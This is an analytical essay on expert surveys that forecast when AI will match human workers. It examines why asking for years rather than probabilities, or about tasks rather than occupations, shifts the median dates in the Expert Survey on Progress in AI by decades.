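# Framing effects in expert AI surveys and the agreement between forecasting methods

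## How AI arrival dates are forecast

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match human workers usually reach the public as a single year. Some of the most quoted years come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts sends to people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results of the October 2023 round. One group of respondents was asked about machines outperforming people at every task, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. The combined forecast of another group, who were asked about every occupation, did not reach 50% until 2116.

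The two dates from 2023 are 69 years apart, even though an occupation seems to be little more than a collection of tasks. The gap was also over sixty years in 2016 and 2022. A reader could take from the same survey either a date within the working life of today's students or one that hardly any of the respondents will live to see.

### From a probability curve to a median year

A careful forecaster usually spreads probability over many years rather than picking one year for a technology to arrive. The standard way to draw this is a cumulative curve, with years on the horizontal axis and the probability that the technology has arrived by each year on the vertical axis. The curve never falls, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041.

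Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 answers to the question about tasks. The combined curve gives a 20% probability of arrival by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. It is steep at the start, rising 20 points in the eight years after 2023, and has a very long tail, taking 63 years to rise from 50% to 80%.

The median year is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, here 2047. It means only that the forecaster thinks arrival before 2047 is about as likely as arrival later or never. It need not be the most likely year, and it gives no information about the tail, since it would stay the same if the 80% point moved from 2110 to 2300. The waiting time, which is the number of years from the date of a forecast to its median year, is often more useful for comparing forecasts made at different times. In 2023 it was 24 years for all tasks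 and 93 for all occupations.

Researchers can ask a person for points on such a curve in two ways. In a fixed-years question, they name future years and ask for the probability that the event will have happened by each. In a fixed-probabilities question, they name probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and ask how many years it will take to reach each. Someone with a settled curve in mind would give points on that same curve either way.

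### The main methods and what goes into them

Surveys are one method among several. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review most of the others for the research organization RAND. (Language models did the primary drafting of that review and human researchers checked and revised it, which is a reason to go back to the original studies on points of detail.)

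**Surveys of researchers** collect the judgment of people who work on the technology, once and without much discussion. These people know the technical obstacles first-hand, and repeating the same questions shows how opinion in the field changes. But, as Grace and colleagues say of their own respondents, they are experts in AI research, not forecasting. They also have no track record of predicting this event. Sarma and colleagues cite an older analysis by Armstrong and Sotala, based on a small dataset, in which forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were writing.

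**Panels of trained forecasters** rely on people with a record of accuracy, above all superforecasters, who are generalists who have done unusually well at predicting geopolitical events. They work from past frequencies, current news and often each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, surveys superforecasters alongside AI experts and the public. The groups' forecasts can differ a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI might soon fit as much progress into two years as occurred from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. It is unclear how far skill at forecasting geopolitics carries over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*,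 scored several groups against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both underestimated it, superforecasters by more.

Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold let large numbers of people post probabilities or trade on outcomes, and reward accuracy with points or winnings. The combined forecast draws on whatever the participants know and can change within days of a new model's release. A platform also needs a rule for deciding when the event has happened. "Human-level AI" is too vague for that, so question writers substitute a list of concrete tests. Sarma and colleagues think this narrowing probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates. They also point out that traders on distant questions have to lock up money for decades, which leaves the market thinly traded and its prices fairly easy to move.

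Some forecasts extrapolate trends in computing power or in measured AI abilities. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model starts from estimates of how much computation the human brain performs and projects when AI developers will have a comparable amount available. Its inputs include hardware costs, spending and the efficiency of algorithms. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the resulting date by decades. A newer approach extrapolates what AI systems can do. The evaluation organization METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, and later data pointed to a faster pace. Going from one-hour tasks to forty-hour tasks takes a little over five doublings, or roughly three years at the seven-month rate.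 The forecaster still has to choose which task length counts as arrival, because the measurements don't determine it.

**Base rates from past technologies.** A forecaster can also set aside the details of AI and look at how often comparable inventions have arrived. Suppose that inventions of similar ambition have had a 1% chance of arriving in any given year. The probability that AI has still not arrived after *n* years is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below one half after 69 years. At 3% a year, this takes 23 years. The result depends mostly on which past inventions the forecaster considers comparable. The historical record may be a better guide to how fast a technology spreads once it exists. In American manufacturing, for example, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it.

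These inputs overlap. A superforecaster may well have read Cotra, and a survey respondent may have seen the METR trend on social media.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

ESPAI's design makes it possible to check a forecasting method against itself. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the survey four times. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The results of the 2024 round were still listed as coming soon in October 2025, but AI Impacts has since published them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought".

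For the 2023 round, the team collected the names of everyone who had published the year before at five large conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The 2022 round had covered only NeurIPS and ICML. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 of these researchers (92%), and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The team received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. It had tested whether payment would help in a pilot with about a thousand researchers in a paid group and as many in an unpaid one. It then offered everyone $50.

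The survey had a 15% response rate. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods cites research suggesting that a mailing of this size should expect roughly 10%, and notes that a comparable recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI risk. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the last page. Still, most of the researchers whom the team reached did not answer, and those who did were not perfectly representative of the field. For instance, people who had taken their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and they expected human-level AI earlier, so a fully representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

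The response rate matters much less than it might seem for explaining the gap between 2047 and 2116, because the survey software assigned versions of the questions at random. Half of the participants got fixed-years questions throughout, and half got fixed-probabilities questions. Separately, some were asked about tasks (1,714 answers) and others about occupations (774 answers). Any traits peculiar to researchers who answer surveys are therefore equally common in each group, apart from chance. If the groups then give very different dates, the difference must come from the questions they read. A drug trial with unrepresentative volunteers can show that a drug works for the same reason.

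A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by wording or format that should not matter to someone with a settled, consistent opinion. Grace and colleagues take the term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Establishing a framing effect requires evidence that two wordings produce different answers and a reason to think that a consistent person would answer both alike. The second requirement matters because two wordings may ask about different things. For the two formats, the reason is nearly conclusive, since both ask for points on the same curve. In 2023, the fixed-years version doubled the forecast waiting time for the event. For tasks and occupations, the reason is more open to argument and depends on how the terms are defined.

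### Tasks and occupations: the two definitions

The question about tasks concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption.

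The question about occupations concerns the full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", again leaving aside jury service and similar cases. FAOL is reached when people could build such machines for every occupation.

Both definitions end with the same instruction: "Think feasibility, not adoption." They therefore exclude the time businesses need to buy and install the machines, so that time should not explain why the FAOL date is later. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have had deployment in mind anyway, although the question did not ask about it.

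Both questions go back to the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that round, reports median answers for FAOL of 50 years to a 10% chance, 100 years to a 50% chance and 200 years to a 90% chance. Such round numbers suggest that many respondents meant something like "a very long time" and had no detailed probability curve in mind. The later FAOL date has had much less attention than the earlier HLMI date. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) announced the 2022 round's headline figure of 37 years to HLMI and remarked that it was biased by leaving out the FAOL answers, which had been "strikingly later" in 2016.

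### Agreement between methods

When surveys, platforms and computing models all give about the same date, people who use AI forecasts naturally trust that date more than any one method would justify. Sarma and colleagues make a cautious inference of this kind. They observe that estimates from several methods have all moved earlier, and they take this consistency to strengthen the evidence, though they do not endorse a date.

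Suppose a prediction platform forecasts 2045. That is only two years from the survey's date for tasks, which looks like striking confirmation, but 71 years from its date for occupations. Both survey dates come from the same population in the same month, so whether the two methods agree depends on which of two similar questions someone chose for the headline. When one method produces such different dates, it is unclear what its agreement with other methods shows.

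## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The survey's framing effects are simplest to measure on the HLMI question, where everyone read the same definition and the only difference was whether they were asked for years or probabilities.

### Two questions about one curve

Let F(t) be the probability that a person gives to HLMI arriving within *t* years. The person answers a fixed-years question with F(t) and a fixed-probabilities question with the inverse, F⁻¹(p), which is the number of years at which F reaches the probability *p*. If F⁻¹(50%) is 20 years, then F(20) must be 50%.

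Suppose a researcher says on Monday that it will take 20 years to reach a 50% chance of HLMI. On Tuesday, having learned nothing new, she says that the chance of HLMI within 20 years is 30%. If a ticket pays $100 if HLMI arrives within 20 years, then, leaving aside interest and her attitude to risk, she should be willing to buy it for $50 on Monday and sell it for $30 on Tuesday, and she would lose $20 whether or not HLMI arrives.

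Another kind of inconsistency is easier to miss. Suppose that on Tuesday she says instead that there is a 50% chance within 40 years. Both of her answers sound reasonable, and they don't strictly contradict each other. But if the chance is 50% within 20 years and still 50% within 40, HLMI has no chance of arriving in the two decades between, which hardly anyone believes.

No ESPAI respondent answered in both formats, so the survey can't catch any individual in a contradiction like this. It can show one between groups. Suppose that everyone has a settled curve, and that the median answer among people asked for years is 20 years to a 50% chance. Then half of that group think HLMI is at least 50% likely within 20 years. Random assignment gives the other group much the same mix of curves, so about half of them should think so too, and their median answer about the 20-year mark should be close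 to 50%. (This works for medians but not for averages, since the average of people's years need not match the average of their probabilities.)

### The answers in each format

The 2023 answers fail this test. Adamczewski tabulated the raw responses, before any curve fitting. Among those asked for years, the median answers were 5 years to a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years to a 50% chance and 50 years to a 90% chance. Among those asked for probabilities, the median answers were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The first group's answers therefore imply a 50% chance within 20 years, compared with the second group's median of 30%. The second group also placed both the 10% and 50% chances twice as far in the future.

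Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves. The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years for the 875 people asked for years, and after 34 years for the 837 asked for probabilities. The raw medians also differ by a factor of two, so the curve fitting can't be the cause.

The effect is large even compared with the considerable disagreement among researchers. For retail salespeople, Adamczewski found that the median researcher asked for the probability of full automation within 20 years answered 50%. Among researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, an answer of 20 years was at the 85th percentile, longer than most of the group's answers.

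Earlier rounds of the survey show a difference in the same direction. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median researcher asked for a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years ahead, while the median researcher asked for the probability within 40 years gave 30%. A regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* puts the effect at −0.34 on a logarithmic scale, meaning that people asked for years gave waiting times about 29% shorter, though the statistical support was modest (p = 0.044). In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast was 29 years for those asked for years and 46 for those asked for probabilities (Grace, 2022).

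A separate team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), found the effect in late 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences and analyzed 289 forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. It defined this as machines being able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is less demanding than ESPAI's definition. The team then tried to predict how long each person expected this to take, using the question format and the person's background, citations, workplace and familiarity with AI safety.

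People asked for a year gave waiting times about 43% shorter, not 57% shorter as Zhang and colleagues write, because their coefficient of −0.57 applies to the logarithm of the waiting time. They also call format the only significant predictor in the full model, although their table marks one other, an undergraduate degree from Asia, at a weaker level of significance.

They ask anyone citing these results to mention that none would remain significant under Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when a study tests many variables, because some may appear significant by chance. Chance is less of a concern for format than for the other variables, because the 2016 survey had already given reason to expect this effect, and the 2022 and 2023 rounds found it again.

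The waiting time in the fixed-years format was about 1.4 times as long as in the fixed-probabilities format in 2016, 1.8 times in 2019, 1.6 times in 2022 and 2.0 times in 2023. The first two ratios come from regressions on individual answers and the last two from combined curves, so the apparent increase may mean little.

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast fell by 12 years in both formats, from 29 years to 17 among people asked for years and from 46 to 34 among people asked for probabilities. A bias that stays about the same from one round to the next cancels out of this comparison, so the survey can be a better guide to changes in opinion than to the date itself. The mix of formats must stay constant for this to work. Earlier surveys of HLMI dates generally asked for years, and they would probably have reported later dates if they had asked for probabilities.

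### A survey with no clear effect

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They used both formats to ask when an AI system will have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, pooled the two groups, and found no significant difference between the two formats' median years (p = 0.882).

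The raw answers are less reassuring. The median AI researcher asked for years gave 2100 as the year for a 90% chance, while the median researcher asked about 2100 gave 70%, which is the usual gap. The gap seems to reverse for earlier dates. Researchers asked for years gave 2030 for a 10% chance and 2050 for 50%. A straight line between those points implies about 18% by 2034, but researchers asked directly about 2034 gave 25%. Asking for probabilities therefore seems to have produced a flatter curve in this survey, whereas in ESPAI it produced a later one. A test that compares only the middles of the curves could easily miss the flattening.

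The result still shows that the format doesn't always produce the doubling seen in ESPAI. The effect may depend on the event, the years offered or who is answering.

### Why the format must be the cause

The survey assigned the formats at random, so the gap can't come from optimists preferring to think in years and skeptics in probabilities. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because each group had more than 800 people and the difference was in the same direction in every round.

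People could still skip questions after being randomly assigned a format. If skeptics who were asked for a year tended to leave the question blank, the remaining answers would look too early. But skipping was rare. Even the most skipped question, about automating the job of AI researcher in the fixed-probabilities format, got answers from 90.3% of those who saw it. If the same share had skipped the HLMI question and all of them were skeptics, the median of the full group would lie at about the 55th percentile of the answers given. The 50th percentile was 20 years and the 85th was 50, so a correction of that size would probably close only a small part of the gap.

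Random assignment doesn't show how the format changes the answers, because the formats differ in several ways at once. One group sees years and writes percentages, and the other does the reverse. The two wordings may also lead respondents to think about different things.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Most respondents probably had no probability curve in mind before they opened the survey. Only 7.6% of those asked in 2023 said they had given a great deal of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive. In the introduction to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts told people to expect the entire questionnaire to take about 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". The wording of a question could easily affect a guess made in a minute or so.

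Wording can change people's estimates even of something they have every reason to have thought about, such as how long they will live. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) asked some people for the chance that they would live to a given age or beyond, and others for the chance that they would die by that age. The two chances should add up to 100%, but the answers implied life expectancies roughly seven to nine years longer when the question was about living. Payne and colleagues conclude that people form the belief when asked for it, from whatever the wording brings to mind.

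Both of Payne and colleagues' versions asked for probabilities at stated ages, so their experiment did not compare the two formats used in ESPAI. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) compared two ways of eliciting people's probability curves for uncertain quantities, one that fixed the probabilities and one that fixed the values. They found slight but consistent advantages for fixing the values. These differences are much smaller than a doubling, which suggests that something about forecasts of advanced AI makes the format matter more than usual.

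### Testing the explanations against the answers

The 2016 survey is useful for comparing explanations because it asked about specific occupations in both formats. The table shows the cases where the raw medians allow a direct comparison at the same number of years ahead, and it also includes the 2023 result for HLMI. The raw medians come from AI Impacts and Adamczewski. If format made no difference, the last two columns would be identical.

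| Event and survey year | Years ahead | Chance by then, from people asked for years | Chance by then, from people asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, 2016 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver, 2016 | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson, 2016 | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon, 2016 | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon, 2016 | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher, 2016 | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI, 2016 | 40 | 50% | 30% |
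| HLMI, 2023 | 20 | 50% | 30% |

The 2016 figures for occupations are rough because only about a hundred people answered those questions across both formats. Even so, the fixed-years answers are later in every row except the first, both for events that respondents thought were near and for those they thought were distant.

The numbers in a question often influence people who are unsure of the answer. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from a survey by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. In ESPAI, a respondent who reads "10 years, 20 years, 50 years" may assume that the survey team expects the event within that range.

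This would push answers in the observed direction for truck drivers, because the people asked for years had placed the event at the near end of that range, but in the opposite direction for the job of AI researcher. For that job, the people asked for years said the event would reach a 90% chance in 100 years, so a list ending at 50 years should have made it seem closer. But those who saw the list gave only a 10% chance within 50 years, while the other group's answers imply 50%.

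**Even spreading.** Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, identified a more specific version of this pull: when an assessor divides the possibilities into categories, people start from an equal probability for each and adjust too little. They found this bias in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

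The 2023 HLMI question divided the future into four periods: the first ten years, the next ten, the twenty after that, and everything later. Giving each period an equal share of the probability would put 25% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 40. Linear interpolation between the answers of respondents asked for years gives almost the same figures, about 23%, 50% and 77%. If the respondents asked for probabilities had held similar opinions, leaning toward equal shares would hardly have changed their answers. But they gave 10%, 30% and 50%, so even spreading can't account for the difference between the two groups on HLMI. It could account for the rows on truck drivers and retail salespeople, where it would lower high probabilities.

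Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) showed in *Subjective Probability Intervals* that when people have to produce a range that should contain an unknown quantity with a given probability, they are badly overconfident and make the range too narrow. The overconfidence almost disappears when they are given a range and asked how likely it is to contain the quantity. Experts who name the years for 10% and 90% are producing a range, whereas giving probabilities for stated years is closer to judging one.

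This explanation predicts that people asked for years will give curves that are too steep, with the 10% year too late and the 90% year too early. It does not predict a shift in the 50% year. The truck driver answers fit this pattern, since the two formats agree at 50% and differ at higher probabilities. The answers about subjective experience that Dreksler and colleagues collected also fit it. For HLMI in 2023, however, people asked for years reached 10% after 5 years and those asked for probabilities reached it after 10, which is the opposite of the predicted order. The years also rose by a factor of four between the 10% and 50% points in both formats (from 5 to 20 and from 10 to 40), so neither group's curve is steeper on a proportional scale.

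The three probabilities in the fixed-years question are cumulative, so the answer for 40 years should include the chance of arrival in the first 20. Some respondents evidently misread this. Across all the milestone questions in 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded answers from about 200 participants because the probabilities fell over time, which cumulative probabilities can't do. They also removed sets of answers that added up to exactly 100% if the same participant had given falling probabilities elsewhere.

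Respondents who thought the question asked about separate periods would usually have passed these checks if their numbers happened to rise. Their answers would be too low for the second and third years on the list, which matches the direction of the observed gap. But misreading would not affect answers for the first year, because the chance within 10 years is the same on either reading. The median answer there was 10%, compared with about 23% implied by the answers of people asked for years. Misreading may add to the effect in later years, but it does not explain the gap at 10 years.

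**Respondents have no obvious way to answer "never".** To answer a fixed-probabilities question, respondents must assume that the event's probability will eventually reach 90%. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that the event never happens has no correct number of years to write for 90%. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the answers they collected in this format may be too early because respondents could not select "never".

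ESPAI respondents could answer "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. Hardly anyone did so for HLMI. The average answer for the 90% point in Adamczewski's table is 457,000 years, which is what four such entries among 875 answers would produce. Respondents who doubted that HLMI would ever arrive seem to have given an ordinary number of years instead, perhaps by assuming for the sake of the question that it would.

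This explanation fits the HLMI medians well. If the typical respondent gives HLMI a 40% chance of never arriving, and people asked for years leave this possibility out, then their "50%" is half of the remaining 60%, or 30% overall. In 2023, people asked for years put their "50%" at 20 years, and people asked about the 20-year mark gave 30%. In 2016, the first group put it at 40 years, and the second again gave 30% for that mark. By the same reasoning, the first group's "90%" is 54% overall. In 2023 they put it at 50 years, in line with the second group's 50% at 40 years.

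There are three reasons to be cautious about this explanation. First, the numbers would match equally well if people asked for probabilities lowered all of them by two fifths out of caution. Second, a 40% chance that HLMI never arrives seems high. When Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers directly for the chance that AI will *never* have subjective experience, which seems at least as doubtful as HLMI, the median was 10% and the average 29%. Third, the explanation can't hold for every occupation. It would require an 80% chance that the work of AI researchers is never automated, and about a 33% chance for retail salespeople. But the median respondent in 2016 gave a 91.5% chance that retail salespeople would be automated within 50 years, which leaves at most 8.5% for never.

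Payne and colleagues' account suggests a broader version of the same idea, in which answers depend on the reasons that come to mind. People asked "How many years until there is an even chance?" tend to imagine how the event would happen. The question "How likely is it within 20 years?" leaves open whether it will happen at all, so obstacles come to mind more easily. If so, the fixed-years format should produce later dates along the whole curve, for both near and distant events, even if no one holds a definite probability that the event will never happen.

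Of the explanations here, this one and the missing "never" best predict the direction of the HLMI results. The account based on reasons explains more of the results in the table, but it is the easiest to fit to any result after the fact. If the effect had gone the other way, someone could have argued that naming a specific year makes an event more vivid. For now it is a reasonable guess. Several of these mechanisms may well operate at once, with even spreading and narrow ranges mattering more for events that people expect soon.

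### Data that could separate the explanations

The 2019 survey contains an accidental test of whether the years offered influence people's answers. For narrow milestones such as writing a bestselling novel, Zhang and colleagues changed the years in the fixed-years format from 10, 20 and 50 to 1, 5 and 10. For human-level machine intelligence, they kept the old years in their main sample. If the years offered influence answers, the milestone forecasts should have moved earlier while the main forecast stayed about the same. Thirteen of the 18 milestones that both surveys covered did move earlier, the bestseller by almost 25 years, while the main forecast stayed close to where it was, going from 2058 to 2060.

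AI also made real progress on language between 2016 and 2019, which could explain the bestseller result even if the way the question was asked had no effect. A change in wording worked in the opposite direction. The 2016 question was when a milestone would be feasible, and the 2019 question was when someone would achieve it and make it public, which can only be later. A further hint comes from a small group who took part in both surveys. Those who were asked for years, who had seen no change in the numbers offered, gave later dates for the milestones in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.041).

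Splitting the main 2019 sample by format would be more informative. If the shift toward earlier dates appears only among people who saw the new list of years, the list probably caused it. If the shift appears in both formats, the likely cause is progress in AI. Each milestone has an average of only 36.5 forecasts, so the analysis would have to pool the milestones to have much chance of finding a difference between the formats.

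The data from Dreksler and colleagues could test the explanation based on "never", because they asked separately for the probability of "never". If the explanation is right, the gap between formats should appear mainly among respondents who gave "never" a high probability, and be close to zero among those who gave it none. The explanation might also account for their null result, since the median researcher gave "never" a probability of only 10%.

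ESPAI also asked respondents how much they had thought about when HLMI will arrive, and their answers offer another test of what causes the effect. If it comes from forming an opinion on the spot, it should be smaller among researchers who have thought about the timing a great deal. If it comes from a format that leaves no obvious place for "never", those researchers should show it about as strongly as anyone else. However, they make up only 7.6% of respondents, which is a small group once divided by format.

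A future survey could be more direct by asking the same people both questions, with other questions in between. Anyone who answered 20 years when asked for the year with a 50% chance, but later gave a 30% chance for 20 years, could then see both answers together and choose which to revise. Some would probably have no preference, which would be worth knowing before treating either answer as their forecast.

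## Asking about all tasks or about all occupations

Asking for probabilities instead of years doubles the forecast waiting time for HLMI. Asking about occupations instead of tasks nearly quadruples the forecast wait, from 24 years to 93 in the 2023 survey. The probability and year questions clearly concern the same event. It is less clear that the questions about "every task" and "every occupation" do, because a job might involve something that no list of tasks contains.

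### The gap in each round

The table shows when the combined forecasts reach a 10% and a 50% chance, according to the 2025 article by Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | FAOL, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% | FAOL answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 774 |

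(The text of the article gives 2136 for FAOL in 2016. The 2138 in its table matches the 122 years reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*)

Counting from the date of each survey, the wait for FAOL was 2.7 times the wait for HLMI in the 2016 survey, 3.7 times in 2022 and 3.9 times in 2023. The waits until a 10% chance of each differ by similar factors, so the gap does not come only from how people imagine the distant future.

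Between 2022 and 2023, both waiting times fell by a little over a third, which was 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 26 years later, so the two questions lead to opposite conclusions about whether researchers became more optimistic over that period. This difference may be noise, because the FAOL question received only 97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

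### From every task to every occupation

If HLMI exists, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Any occupation, such as surgery, is either one large task or a collection of smaller ones. If it is one task, machines can do it better and more cheaply by assumption. If it is a collection, they can do each part better and more cheaply, and so presumably the whole. FAOL has therefore arrived too.

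If this is right, FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, and its median year can't be later. It could well be earlier, because people do many things that belong to no occupation and the FAOL definition requires only that machines "could be built" for each job. Taken literally, then, the definitions rule out the gap in the table, where FAOL comes later.

AI Impacts evidently considered the questions closely related. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists the occupations question as one of three ways to elicit a forecast of HLMI, and AI Impacts (2022) labeled that part of its questionnaire "HLMI via jobs". Adamczewski considers it legitimate to treat the two as framings of a single question. Grace and colleagues are more careful, writing that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close, and that they don't know what explains the gap.

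### Whether a job is more than its tasks

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) distinguishes jobs from the tasks that make them up. It notes that an AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. This is a good reason not to equate partial automation with job loss, but it is a weaker argument when machines can do *all* of a lawyer's tasks. The paper itself describes the FAOL question as logically equivalent to the HLMI question.

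A better objection is that doing each part of a job well doesn't guarantee doing the whole job well. One machine may draft contracts and another interview clients, while none decides which clients to take on or checks that the contract fits what the client said. But deciding and checking are also part of a lawyer's work, so HLMI covers them if "every task" includes choosing, combining and checking the other tasks.

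The objection holds only if respondents understood "task" in a narrower sense than the definition's. They may have, because AI researchers spend much of their time on benchmarks, where a task has a fixed input and a score, and few benchmarks resemble long-running work such as managing a law firm for a year. If they did, the HLMI date is a forecast of something easier than HLMI as defined.

In a 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked attendees of three AI conferences when AI systems would collectively be able to do given shares of the tasks that people are paid to do, at the level of a typical person. The median answers for a 50% chance were 10 years for half of the tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. By these medians, going from 90% to 99% would take another 25 years, as long as reaching 90%. If people take "every task" to mean nearly every task, but take "all occupations"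 to include the very last one, their answers could differ by decades even if their beliefs are consistent.

In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues suggest, based on their experience testing the questions, that some people may include physical manipulation when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. This would explain a later FAOL date if respondents saw physical work as the main obstacle, but they don't seem to. The survey asked them to name an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable. In 2023, the most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment, sports and media (39). No construction or repair trade was in the top five. Respondents also expected machines to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, and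 to research and write a good machine learning paper within 19.

**Responsibility** is harder to assess. Patients and courts may want a human being who answers for a decision. Both definitions exclude intrinsic advantages of being human, but it is unclear whether legal liability is one of them, since legislators could change who is liable. Responsibility comes to mind more readily when the question is about occupations. "Reading an X-ray" suggests a technical problem, whereas "radiologist" suggests someone who signs the report. The answers for healthcare and management might reflect this, but there are more answers for computing and science.

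The preprint also raises the possibility that respondents included adoption despite the instruction to ignore it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by repeating the reminder to consider "feasibility, not adoption" in the question about the last occupation, just before the question about FAOL (*2016 ESPAI questions printout*). Some respondents will have overlooked it anyway. But even a delay as long as the one between factories adopting electricity and becoming more productive would account for perhaps half of the 69 years.

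### Single jobs that arrive after "every task"

The strongest comparison against treating both sets of answers as consistent forecasts involves only one job, AI researcher. AI research consists of tasks, and HLMI means that machines do all tasks better than people, so machines should be able to do AI research by the time HLMI arrives. But in 2016, according to AI Impacts, the median respondent asked for years gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and of automating AI researchers' work within 50. Respondents asked for probabilities gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years, but only a 1% chance that machines could do AI researchers' work by then.

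The difference is even larger in that year's combined forecasts. Among respondents who took their first degree in Asia, the forecasts were 30 years for HLMI and 109 years for the job of AI researcher. Among those who took it in North America, they were 74 and 124 years. In the 2023 results that Grace and colleagues chart, the forecast dates for surgeons and AI researchers are both later than the date for HLMI.

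Much of the gap therefore exists even when respondents don't have to imagine every occupation being automated. Many people who answered the HLMI question probably didn't go through the hardest tasks one by one. If they had thought of AI research and shared the other group's beliefs about it, they could not have given the dates they did.

Answers about FAOL, by contrast, seem to be close to those for the last occupation to be automated. In 2016, respondents who were asked for a number of years gave a median of 100 years for a 50% chance of automating that occupation. AI Impacts' page gives 90 years for FAOL, which would mean that some respondents expected all occupations to be automated before the last one was. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 100 years, which removes the contradiction. With either figure, respondents may have reused the number they had just given for the last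 occupation.

### The raw answers about occupations

Adamczewski's tabulation of the 2023 answers shows how far respondents were from agreeing on a date for FAOL.

| Question about FAOL | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to a 10% chance | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Years to a 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Years to a 90% chance | 35 | 100 | 500 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
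| Chance within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Chance within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

Forecasts for HLMI and FAOL differ greatly within each question format. Respondents asked for a number of years put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away and a 50% chance of FAOL 70 years away. They expected FAOL to take longer to reach a 10% chance than HLMI to reach a 50% chance. Respondents asked for probabilities gave HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance.

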